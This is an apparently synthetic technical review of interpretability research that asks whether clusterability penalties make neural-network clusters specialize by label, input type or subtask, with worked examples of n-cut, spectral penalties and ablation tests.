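# Do clusters created by clusterability penalties specialize? Evidence on labels, input types and subtasks

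## What a clusterability penalty rewards and what specialization would look like

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output from the previous layer by a number (the weight of that connection), adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. To find good weights, a training algorithm runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss measures only how good the answers are, so it doesn't reward keeping different jobs in different parts of the network. In a standard layer, every neuron can affect every neuron in the next layer.

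A clusterability penalty is an extra term in that loss which makes connections between groups of neurons costly. The quantity to minimize becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, P(W),$$

where $W$ stands for the weights, $P(W)$ grows with the amount of weight running between groups, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters next to getting the answers right. The groups are the clusters. With a large enough $\lambda$ the network ends up in pieces that barely connect, and the question is whether those pieces then do different work.

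Researchers want specialized clusters because they could then study one cluster without first understanding the rest of the network. They could also delete the cluster responsible for an unwanted ability and leave the other abilities intact.

### Two measures of separation

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, introduced the first of the penalties discussed here. They treat a network as a weighted graph in which each neuron is a point and each connection is a line with a thickness equal to the absolute value of its weight. The degree of a neuron is the total thickness of the lines that meet it. The volume of a cluster $X$, written $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of the degrees of its neurons, and $W(X,\bar X)$ is the total thickness of the lines that run from $X$ to everything outside it. For a division into $k$ clusters the normalized cut, or n-cut, is

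$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The n-cut divided by $k$ is the probability that a randomly chosen connection leads out of its cluster, where we first pick a cluster uniformly at random and then pick one of the connection ends attached to its neurons, with probability proportional to the connection's strength. If the n-cut is zero, no connections run between clusters.

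An n-cut can be low for uninteresting reasons. Filan and colleagues sometimes got a value near zero because a few neurons had become disconnected from the rest of the network, and they retrained in those cases. They also compared each trained network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer, since any unevenness in the weights produces some clusterability.

The other measure is the clusterability score $C$ of Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. It applies to a single weight matrix, the table of all connections from one layer to the next, once each neuron on both sides has a cluster:

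$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

This is the share of the squared weights that stays inside clusters. It is 1 for full separation and about $1/k$ for $k$ equal clusters drawn at random. Training then rewards a high $C$. (An earlier version by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, used the weights without squaring them, under the name enmeshment loss.)

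Take four neurons feeding four others, with the first two on each side in cluster A and the last two in cluster B. Rows are the sending neurons and columns the receiving ones:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&3&1&1\\3&-3&1&1\\1&1&3&3\\1&1&-3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Eight weights of size 3 lie within the clusters and contribute 72 when squared. Eight weights of size 1 run between them and contribute 8, so $C = 72/80 = 0.9$. For the n-cut, the crossing thickness is 8 and the volume of each cluster is 32, which gives $8/32 + 8/32 = 0.5$. Each term is the chance, here one in four, that a connection end picked from that cluster in proportion to its weight leads outside. Squaring discounts weak connections, so $C$ can be 0.9 even when a quarter of the total weight crosses between clusters.

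$C$ also depends on where the boundary lies. If the odd-numbered neurons form one cluster and the even-numbered neurons the other, the same matrix scores $40/80 = 0.5$, the chance value. Golechha and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves networks close to chance. When a clustering algorithm divided a layer of an image classifier in two, $C$ reached only 0.6. For their penalized networks, they arbitrarily cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons instead of searching for good clusters, and the penalty cleared out the connections between blocks. The boundaries in those networks therefore carry no information about the task, because they were set before the network had learned anything.

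### Why the penalty leaves the division of work open

One can see what the penalty does to each weight by differentiating $C$:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{2W_{ij}}{\sum W^2}\times\begin{cases}1-C & \text{within a cluster}\\ -C & \text{between clusters}\end{cases}$$

Training for a high $C$ pushes weights within clusters away from zero and weights between clusters towards it, each in proportion to its present size. $C$ is calculated from the weights alone, without images, labels or activations. The same is true of the n-cut, and Filan and colleagues state that their definition refers only to the learned weights. Replacing cluster A's block of the matrix with random numbers that have the same sum of squares would ruin whatever A had been computing but leave $C$ unchanged.

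Any preference for a meaningful division must therefore come from the task loss, which could well supply one. Suppose a task consists of two largely independent computations. A network with a separate cluster for each computation loses little when the weights between clusters shrink, whereas a network that spreads each computation over both clusters loses connections it was using. On such a task, the task loss and the clusterability penalty together favour the meaningful division. Filan and colleagues similarly conjectured that clusterability arises from parts of a network computing different things independently.

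Other arrangements also avoid crossing weights. Each cluster can do the entire task if it is big enough, or each can compute a partial answer to everything and the next layer can add the partial answers together. Both arrangements satisfy the penalty as well as specialization does, and they may do as well on the task loss. The argument for specialization therefore assumes that splitting the work along meaningful lines gives a lower task loss than copying it or splitting it some other way. Whether that holds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

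Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, use terms from neuroscience to distinguish two kinds of modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network divides into densely connected groups, and functional modularity is the degree to which its parts perform specialized and distinct functions. In their small networks, structural modularity did not guarantee functional modularity. They also take four properties from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules. A module carries out a sub-function of the whole, operates only on particular kinds of input, can be damaged without harming other modules, and has restricted access to outside information. Only the last property is close to what $C$ measures.

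### What would count as specialization

Suppose a network sorts pictures into four labels: red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. Its clusters could specialize by label, with one detecting the two red labels and the other the two blue ones. They could specialize by input type, with one processing photographs and the other pencil drawings, regardless of the colours and shapes shown. Or they could specialize by subtask, with one identifying the colour and the other the shape, so that the network needs both to determine the label.

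A group of neurons that respond similarly to changes in the input may have no coherent effect on the output. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) grouped neurons first by how they respond to changes in the input, and then by how changes in them affect the output. The two methods produced largely different groups.

Whether a network counts as specialized can depend on whether we divide its work by input or by subtask. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks, without a clusterability penalty, to add two separate pairs of numbers, then searched for the weights each sum needed. In a recurrent network (one that processes its input over several steps), removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 2 percent and left accuracy on the second at 100 percent. The network had specialized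 almost perfectly by input but not by subtask, because it had learned addition twice, with separate weights for each pair.

Specialization can also fail in two ways, because clusters are redundant or because they are arbitrary fragments. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) describes an ideal modular network by three conditions: every subtask is necessary for good performance, only one group of neurons carries out each subtask, and each group carries out only one. Redundancy breaks the second condition, since several clusters can each do the same work alone. An arbitrary fragment is a cluster that does part of the computation but matches no label, input type or subtask anyone could name. It contributes to many subtasks without completing any. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and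 Haroun, 2026) likewise points out that a network can consist of modules and still hold its information in a redundant or entangled form.

### The ON and OFF tests

Golechha and colleagues use two interventions to find out what a cluster does. In the ON test, they keep one cluster, set the outputs of all the others in that layer to zero, and measure accuracy on each label. High accuracy on a label means the cluster is sufficient for that label. In the OFF test, they set one cluster's outputs to zero and keep the rest. If accuracy on a label drops sharply, the cluster is necessary for that label.

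Suppose the four-label network has a single hidden layer in two clusters, A and B, with no connections across the boundary, so $C = 1$ for the weights entering that layer. Assume each cluster receives enough of the picture to do any of the jobs below. A shared readout, a final layer outside the penalty, adds A's and B's contributions to each label's score, and the label with the highest score is the answer. The complete network is always right. Four very different divisions of work fit this description.

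- Labels divided: A recognizes the red labels and B the blue ones. Each cluster always raises the score of one of its own two labels, strongly if the label is present and faintly if not.
- Full copies: A and B both recognize all four labels.
- Colour and shape: A raises both red scores or both blue scores, B both circle scores or both square scores, and only the correct label gets a push from each.
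- Scattered cues: many weak cues point to each label, and each cluster has picked up an arbitrary half of them.

With only two clusters, leaving only A on is the same as switching B off, so each row of the table gives the ON result for one cluster and the OFF result for the other. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Division of work | Intervention | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square |
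|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels divided | A ON = B OFF | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Labels divided | B ON = A OFF | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Full copies | A ON = B OFF | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Full copies | B ON = A OFF | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Colour and shape | A ON = B OFF | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Colour and shape | B ON = A OFF | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Scattered cues | A ON = B OFF | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
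| Scattered cues | B ON = A OFF | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The value of $C$ is 1 in all eight rows, so it is no help in choosing between them. The accuracies do better. When the clusters divide the labels, the result is a double dissociation: removing A harms only the red labels and removing B harms only the blue ones. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience, and they adopt it for artificial networks. Full copies show up as 100 everywhere. Here one needs both tests, because the OFF test alone would give the same perfect row for a cluster that did nothing at all. Left on by itself, an idle cluster would score about 25, the rate of blind guessing. (With more than two clusters the tests become separate measurements, and high ON scores together with harmless OFF results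 are the sign of redundancy.)

A test by label cannot reliably distinguish the last two cases. Hod and colleagues summarize the effect of removing a group of neurons by the average drop in accuracy and by the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit label. Removing A lowers accuracy by an average of 50 points if the clusters divide the labels, 0 if they are copies, 50 if they handle colour and shape, and 30 if they hold scattered cues. The gap is 100 points for divided labels and zero for the other three cases, so a cluster with a clean, nameable job has the same flat profile as a fragment. The difference between average drops of 50 and 30 points does not help either, because the 30 was only an example, and somewhat weaker cues would have made that drop 50 as well.

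A test of the subtask itself does separate them. On its own, the colour cluster always distinguishes red from blue and confuses a red circle only with a red square. A fragment that is right half the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other labels gets the colour right in about 67 percent of cases, and the shape equally often. But someone has to think of testing for colour first. Ten labels can be split into two groups in 511 ways, most of which have no name, and a search through all of them would probably find a few that fit some cluster by chance. Division by input type can be hidden in the same way. If one cluster handled photographs and the other drawings, and the test set had the same mix of both for every label, each cluster's accuracy would again be about the same across labels until someone sorted the pictures by type.

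The 50s in the colour-and-shape rows assume that ties are broken at random. With B off, the two red scores are equal, and in a real network some tiny difference in the readout would probably break every such tie the same way. The row for A might then read 100, 0, 100, 0, which looks like label specialization but isn't. Comparing the two rows would reveal this, because one label would be classified correctly with either cluster alone and another with neither.

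A cluster that fails when tested alone may still have a particular job. It may have come to rely on the other clusters, and switching off most of a layer also gives the readout inputs unlike those it received in training. Béna and Goodman cite work arguing that experiments which damage one part at a time can mislead about causes, even when they are combined into a double dissociation. ON and OFF also act on whole neurons. Saha and colleagues found networks in which removing groups of neurons did not separate two functions, but removing particular combinations of activity, spread over shared neurons, did. A negative result therefore counts against specialization among the clusters tested, but the network may still separate its functions in some other way.

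### Controls

Even a table with the pattern of divided labels is weak evidence for the penalty until one knows what would have appeared without it.

The first comparison is between each cluster and random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. Size has to match because removing forty neurons usually does more damage than removing ten, and the layer has to match because the network depends more on some layers than on others. Hod and colleagues compared each cluster with 19 such groups. In the four-label network with divided labels, a random half of the hidden neurons would contain about half of A and half of B, so its row would be much flatter than the row for A. If the rows for random groups are as uneven as the rows for the clusters, the division into clusters doesn't explain the unevenness.

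A second control is to run the same ON and OFF tests on a network trained without the penalty and divided into blocks in the same places. Ordinary training does not spread labels evenly over neurons. The image classifier of Golechha and colleagues had layers of 64 neurons divided into four blocks. With 16 neurons per block and ten labels, it would be odd if every block were equally useful for all ten. The 2024 paper reported label-by-label results only for the penalized network. The 2025 revision added results for the unpenalized network, where some blocks also favoured particular labels.

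The result also has to hold across several training runs, because training starts from random weights and the same penalty on the same task might divide the labels in one run and duplicate them in the next. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks with their penalty and ten without, Hod and colleagues trained five for each of their smaller set-ups, and Csordás and colleagues generally averaged over ten. The rows should be similarly uneven in each run, but which cluster ends up with which label can differ, because the numbering of the clusters is arbitrary.

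## 2020 to 2021: the first cut penalty and tasks built to divide

Filan and colleagues first studied networks trained without a clusterability penalty. An earlier version of their work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reported that most of the small image classifiers they trained had a lower n-cut than copies with shuffled weights. All of these networks had been pruned, meaning that a final stage of training deleted the smallest 90 percent of their weights. In 2021 the group tried to produce low n-cuts with a penalty. They also extended a series of artificial tasks meant to show why low n-cuts appear without one.

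### From the n-cut to eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues penalized some of the eigenvalues of the network's graph Laplacian, which vary smoothly with the weights and are low when a good division exists. The n-cut itself is harder to use as a penalty because finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical in a large network. A neuron also either belongs to a cluster or doesn't, so its membership can't change gradually during training.

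Suppose we give each neuron $i$ a number $f_i$. Write $A_{ij}$ for the thickness of the line between neurons $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ for the degree of neuron $i$, and consider the ratio

$$R(f)=\frac{\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}.$$

The ratio is low if strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. Giving every neuron the same number makes it zero in any network, so we also require $\sum_i d_i f_i=0$, which forces some numbers to be positive and others negative. The lowest ratio that meets this requirement is the second eigenvalue, $\mu_2$ (the first is the zero above). If a network consists of two unconnected pieces, we can give every neuron in one piece the same positive number and every neuron in the other the same negative number. No connection then joins different numbers, so $\mu_2=0$. A few weak connections between the pieces raise $\mu_2$ only slightly.

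Each further eigenvalue is the lowest ratio for a set of numbers that is uncorrelated with all the earlier sets, again weighting by degree. The $k$-th eigenvalue is zero exactly when the network has at least $k$ separate pieces, a standard fact restated in *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024). The Laplacian matrix is $L=D-A$, where $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. The eigenvalues are the values of $\mu$ for which $Lf=\mu Df$ has a nonzero solution $f$.

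In the eight-neuron matrix from the previous section, we can assign 1 to the neurons in cluster A and −1 to those in cluster B. The eight connections between the clusters have weight 1 and contribute 4 each to the numerator of the ratio, for a total of 32. The denominator is 64 because all eight neurons have degree 8. This gives $\mu_2=0.5$, the same as the n-cut. Halving the weights between the clusters lowers both to 0.29.

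The two don't always coincide, but Cheeger's inequality limits how far apart they can be. Let $\rho$ be the smallest share for which the network can be split in two with neither side sending more than that share of its weight to the other. Then $\mu_2/2\le\rho\le\sqrt{2\mu_2}$. If $\mu_2$ is 0.02, for instance, the network can be split so that at most 20 percent of either side's weight crosses. In *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (2011), Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan proved a version for $k$ groups and the $k$-th eigenvalue. Its upper bound contains a factor that grows with $k$, so it may guarantee nothing when $k$ is large.

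To train on an eigenvalue, one needs to know how each weight affects it. If we scale $f$ so that the bottom of the ratio is 1, the gradient that Filan and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial \mu_k}{\partial W_{ij}}=\operatorname{sgn}(W_{ij})\left[(f_i-f_j)^2-\mu_k\,(f_i^2+f_j^2)\right],$$

provided that no other eigenvalue has the same value. Between two neurons with equal numbers the bracket is negative, and training strengthens the connection. Between neurons with opposite numbers it is positive for any $\mu_k$ below 2, and training weakens the connection. In the example the bracket is $3/64$ for crossing weights and $-1/64$ for the others.

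The numbers $f$ are computed from the current weights, so the boundary between clusters can move during training, unlike the fixed blocks of Golechha and colleagues. In principle, the boundary could form wherever the task already leaves connections weak, so the clusters might follow something the network has learned.

Rescaling weights can also lower these eigenvalues without separating anything. In a network that replaces negative sums with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant added to its sum) while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function the same. But it changes the line thicknesses, so the penalty would push training toward such rescaling. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled each hidden neuron after every training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate.

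*Fiedler Regularization* (2020) had already proposed adding the second eigenvalue to the loss to make networks less connected. Exact eigenvalues are slow to compute, so both that paper and the later *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks* (2023) use an approximation in practice. Filan and colleagues tested their penalty only on a small network because it was slow to compute. They later noticed that a coding problem had caused most of the slowness, but by then the paper was ready to publish.

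### The penalized digit classifiers

The test network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and classified MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without the penalty and ten with a penalty of 0.1 on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide each network into twelve clusters, before and after pruning. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's weight that leads out of it. This share would be about 92 percent for twelve equal clusters drawn at random.

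| Network | N-cut | Weight leading out | N-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, unpruned | 10.02 | 84% | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalty, unpruned | 8.93 | 74% | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| No penalty, pruned | 7.11 | 59% | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalty, pruned | 5.51 | 46% | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Before pruning, the penalty made networks more clusterable in absolute terms but not relative to shuffled copies of their own weights, although Filan and colleagues report both. The n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell further, to 8.14, so the penalized networks were on average less clusterable than random rearrangements of their weights. The penalty had probably made the weights more uneven, and very uneven weights cluster fairly well in any arrangement. L1 regularization, a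 common penalty on the total size of the weights that doesn't target clusters, had a similar effect in larger MNIST networks, where the n-cut was 9.06, against 6.50 for the shuffles.

After pruning, the penalty did improve the arrangement of the weights. Even so, of the 1.60 by which it lowered the n-cut, 1.12 also appears in the shuffled copies. The error rate rose from 6.6 to 10.4 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that little accuracy was lost. And with 46 percent of the weight still leading out of the average cluster, these are not sealed compartments. (How complete the separation has to be is a question for a later section.)

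Using twelve clusters makes the figures harder to interpret, because a penalty on the second to fourth eigenvalues favors networks that split into four clusters. If a network consisted of four equal, unconnected pieces, each evenly connected inside, dividing every piece into three would leave two thirds of each cluster's weight connecting it to other clusters, for an n-cut of 8. A network that satisfied the penalty perfectly would therefore look mediocre at twelve clusters. Filan and colleagues don't report the n-cut at four.

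They also found a method that needed less computation and worked better. Before training a larger MNIST network, they gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and then trained and pruned as usual. The n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffles, and accuracy was 98.3 percent, compared with 98.4 percent from an ordinary start. (A milder version had little effect in convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.) The tags had no relation to the digits, so if the final clusters still followed them, which the paper doesn't report, the network had learned the task almost perfectly inside an arbitrary division. In that case, a low n-cut with little loss of accuracy would not show that the clusters suit the task.

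Nobody tested what the penalized clusters did. Filan and colleagues measured n-cut and accuracy but didn't switch off any cluster in these networks. The 2020 version includes a small test of that kind on an unpenalized network that classified clothing. Removing one cluster's share of the first layer, about a quarter of the neurons, lowered accuracy by 18.7 points, while removing random groups of the same size lowered it by about 0.4. The cluster clearly mattered, but the test didn't break the drop down by label or kind of image. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), Filan writes that this line of experiments had yet to demonstrate that clusterability has any functional relevance. Tests on ordinary networks followed in 2021 and 2022, and Golechha and colleagues later tested clusters made by a different penalty.

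### Tasks with separable parts

The other experiments changed the task instead of the loss. If clusters form because parts of a network compute different things independently, a task with independent parts should produce a lower n-cut even without a penalty. One of the datasets, Fashion-MNIST, contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST. The main results below are all from after pruning.

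| Task | N-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Halves, same class (MNIST) | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Halves, different classes (MNIST) | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Halves, same class (Fashion) | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
| Halves, different classes (Fashion) | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |
| Polynomials | 8.01 | 9.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Random labels, 60,000 images | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
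| Random labels, 3,000 images | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |

In the "halves" task, each input is two pictures squeezed side by side. In one version both show the same class, which is the answer. In the other the classes are random and the answer is the last digit of their sum, so the network has to recognize both pictures and could use separate neurons for each. With digits, the gap between the networks and their shuffles was much larger for random classes than for matching ones (0.72 against 0.11). With clothing the gap was only slightly larger (0.41 against 0.35), and the n-cut itself was higher for random classes.

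This only loosely fits the idea of a left group and a right group. The version with different classes is also harder, with about 92 percent accuracy on digits compared with 99 percent for the other version, and the extra difficulty alone might alter the weights. The paper could have checked for specialization by switching off each cluster and testing the network on pairs that differed only on the left or only on the right, but it reports no such test.

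A "stack" version for convolutional networks put the two pictures in separate colour channels, because these networks treat all positions in an image much alike. Different classes again gave slightly lower n-cuts, but after pruning, none of the twenty networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. The graph for these networks leaves out the input layer, where the two pictures are still separate, so the n-cut would not reflect any separation there. A reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, liked the side-by-side design but found the paper's results mixed.

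The polynomial task has identifiable subtasks. The network receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and outputs 512 polynomials at once, one for every possible sum of the nine terms $1, x, y, xy, x^2,\dots,x^2y^2$. Computing each term once and then combining them would be efficient. The networks trained on this task had the largest gap to their shuffles in the table, 1.29. Each cluster may have computed a term, but polynomials that share terms also need similar incoming weights, so the clustering algorithm may only have grouped similar outputs. Nobody checked whether removing a cluster damaged one term, such as $xy^2$, and left the others intact.

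Filan and colleagues also trained networks on images of noise with arbitrary labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Their n-cuts stayed in the range of untrained networks before pruning and matched those of their shuffles after pruning. With 3,000 images, networks could memorize the labels, and all ten that did had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, hindered memorization in this experiment. Six of the ten networks trained with it had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles.

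A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter suspected that pruning might produce clusters almost by definition. A reply cited expander graphs, which have few connections but still can't be divided cleanly. Results from the networks that learned nothing also count against the suspicion. Pruning lowered their n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, but no lower than it would have been if the same weights had been placed at random.

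The memorizing networks are a bigger problem for inferring function from the n-cut. They were as clusterable as networks trained on real digits, even though their task had no distinct types of input and no natural subtasks. Their clusters might still have divided the labels, or each might have memorized an arbitrary batch of images. Whatever the clusters did, a lower n-cut than shuffled versions of the same network doesn't by itself show that the network has divided its task into meaningful parts.

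### Mixing lines and digits

The most direct attempt to link clusters to types of input used mixed image datasets. Filan and colleagues had initially thought that clusters form because different regions of a network process different types of input. They made a dataset called LINES, in which each image shows white vertical lines on a black background and is labeled with the number of lines, and mixed it with MNIST. In one mixture, both datasets used all ten labels, so an image of three lines had the same label as a handwritten 3. In the other, labels 0 to 4 came from LINES and 5 to 9 from MNIST.

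They reasoned that if one region handled lines and another handled digits, a network trained on a mixture of the two should have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either source alone. A smaller share of each cluster's weight leads out of it when a network is divided into fewer clusters. In pruned MNIST networks, the average share is 74 percent with twelve clusters, 65 percent with seven and 50 percent with four. If the mixture network consisted of two unconnected halves, dividing it into twelve clusters would put only six in each half, so less weight would cross between clusters than in a single-source network divided into twelve.

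The LINES networks had an n-cut of 7.36 and the MNIST networks 8.88. The mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 with shared labels and 8.26 with separate labels. The order was the same with dropout, at 6.85 for LINES, 6.93 for the mixture with shared labels, 7.78 for the mixture with separate labels and 8.35 for MNIST. The mixture with separate labels had the higher n-cut of the two, even though separate labels should make specialization easier because no output is used for both sources. This is good evidence that the networks did not split into two disconnected halves.

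This result is weaker evidence against partial specialization. Lines and digits arrive through the same pixels, unlike in the halves task, where each picture has its own. The pixels are nodes in the graph that the n-cut measures, so even if every hidden neuron handled only one source, many pixels would need connections to both groups of neurons, and those connections would count as crossing weight. A network might also share its early layers and specialize later. The group did not publish shuffle comparisons for the mixtures, so an intermediate n-cut may reflect an intermediate spread of weight sizes rather than how the network divides its work.

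The 2020 version had also included mixtures with CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, here reduced to small greyscale images. Those networks, which the algorithm cut into four clusters, give a less negative picture. These are the n-cuts without dropout:

| Mixture | Each source alone | Shared labels | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINES and MNIST | 1.60 and 2.00 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
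| LINES and CIFAR-10 | 1.60 and 2.06 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 2.00 and 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.59 |

Both mixtures of digits and photographs had lower n-cuts than either source, with and without dropout, as the hypothesis predicted. The mixture of lines and photographs with separate labels showed this pattern only without dropout. The 2020 version called the results ambiguous and drew no conclusion. It noted that LINES is very artificial and that digits with photographs might be more typical of natural images. The 2021 paper kept only the mixture of lines and digits, and its appendix states that the predicted pattern did not appear, so anyone reading that version alone would underestimate the support for the hypothesis.

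Still, the favourable cases can be explained without specialization. With separate labels, the network has to distinguish only five classes from each source, which could itself lower the n-cut. The lowest n-cut for digits and photographs, 1.59, comes from this arrangement, and the paper gives no n-cut for a network trained on five classes of digits or photographs alone. This explanation doesn't apply to shared labels, but there the n-cut falls much less, from 2.00 to 1.82. In his thesis, Filan describes the dataset experiments as ambiguous and "not predicted by any simple theory".

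The clusters' function would have been easy to test directly on the mixtures, because the source of every image is known. An OFF test scored separately for lines and digits would have revealed any cluster needed only for digits, even in a network with an ordinary n-cut.

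## 2021 to 2022: whether clusters follow inputs, outputs or neither

Hod and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the cut penalty, tested whether groups of neurons that are strongly connected to each other do anything that random groups don't. They used removal tests, which had been missing from the work on penalized digit classifiers, but ran them on ordinary image classifiers trained without a clusterability penalty.

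### Removing clusters from ordinary networks

The smallest networks classified MNIST digits and were either fully connected, with four layers of 256 neurons, or convolutional. A mid-sized VGG, a type of convolutional network, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The largest were ready-made networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, a "neuron" means a channel, the output of one filter over the whole image.

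Hod and colleagues made two graphs of each network. One uses the weights, as the n-cut does. The other connects any two neurons in proportion to how closely their activity is correlated over many images. They then divided each graph into 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet networks, using spectral clustering, which uses the numbers $f$ from the previous section to look for a low n-cut. They clustered the whole network at once and also layer by layer, so each network had four divisions. Where a cluster spanned several layers, they split it at the layer boundaries and tested each piece against its 19 random groups.

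They call a group important if removing it greatly reduces accuracy, and coherent if its neurons are associated with the same feature of the input. One of their three measures of coherence is how much more accuracy the most affected label loses than the least affected one when the group is removed.

The other two measures use feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts an image to maximize the group's total activity. The visualization score is the total activity reached, which is high if a single image can activate the whole group. Hod and colleagues also feed this image to the network and measure how widely the output is spread over the labels. Output concentrated on one label would link the group to that label.

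To combine the comparisons, they rank each cluster among its random groups. A cluster whose removal costs more accuracy than any of the 19 ranks first out of 20 and gets $p=0.025$, the midpoint of the top twentieth. Second place gets 0.075 and last place 0.975. For $n$ clusters, the Fisher statistic is

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

Random ranks give an average $F$ of 0.98. A first place contributes 3.69 to the sum and a last place 0.03, so a few high-ranked clusters can outweigh many low-ranked ones. If a third of the clusters ranked first and the other two thirds last, $F$ would be 1.25, which is above the random average.

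A second number, the effect measure, is the average of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over all clusters, where $x$ is a cluster's result and $\mu$ is the mean result for its random groups. It is 1 if every cluster matches the mean of its random groups and 1.2 if every cluster's result is 1.5 times that mean. Values below 1 are harder to interpret because chance variation alone pulls the average down. For example, if $x$ were 0 for half the clusters and $2\mu$ for the other half, the clusters would match the random groups on average, but the effect measure would be 0.67.

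The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network, the division most relevant to clusterability penalties. Values of $F$ above 0.98 and effects above 1 favour the clusters over random groups. The gaps for two networks are tests that Hod and colleagues did not report.

| Network | Accuracy lost: $F$ | Effect | Gap between labels: $F$ | Effect | Visualization score: $F$ | Effect |
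|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 | – | – |

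Across all four divisions, $F$ for lost accuracy was significantly above chance in 19 of 20 cases. Some clusters mattered more than random groups of the same size, though the typical cluster often didn't. The visualization score was significant in 15 of 20 cases, and four of the five failures came from the small convolutional network. The gap between labels was significant in only two cases, and the spread of the network's answers in at most four. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters are coherent with respect to input features but not labels.

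This is clearest in VGG-16. Removing one of its clusters typically reduced accuracy more than removing random channels did, but the loss was spread more evenly over the 1,000 classes. Hod and colleagues say that clusters were generally less label-specific than random groups. That is doubtful for the MNIST networks, because their values of $F$ are only slightly below chance and the low effect measures could come from chance variation.

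The two significant label results come from the CIFAR-10 network when clustered by its weights. With 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16, $F$ stayed near 2, so the result doesn't depend on the number of clusters. But the effect measure of 0.41 means most clusters had a small gap and a few had a very large one. Those few may have specialized in particular labels. Alternatively, the clustering may have separated heavily used channels from nearly idle ones. Removing an idle cluster harms no label, so its gap is zero, while removing a heavily used one does enough damage to leave a large gap even if the cluster has no special link to any label. Dividing the gap by the average loss would help distinguish these two explanations.

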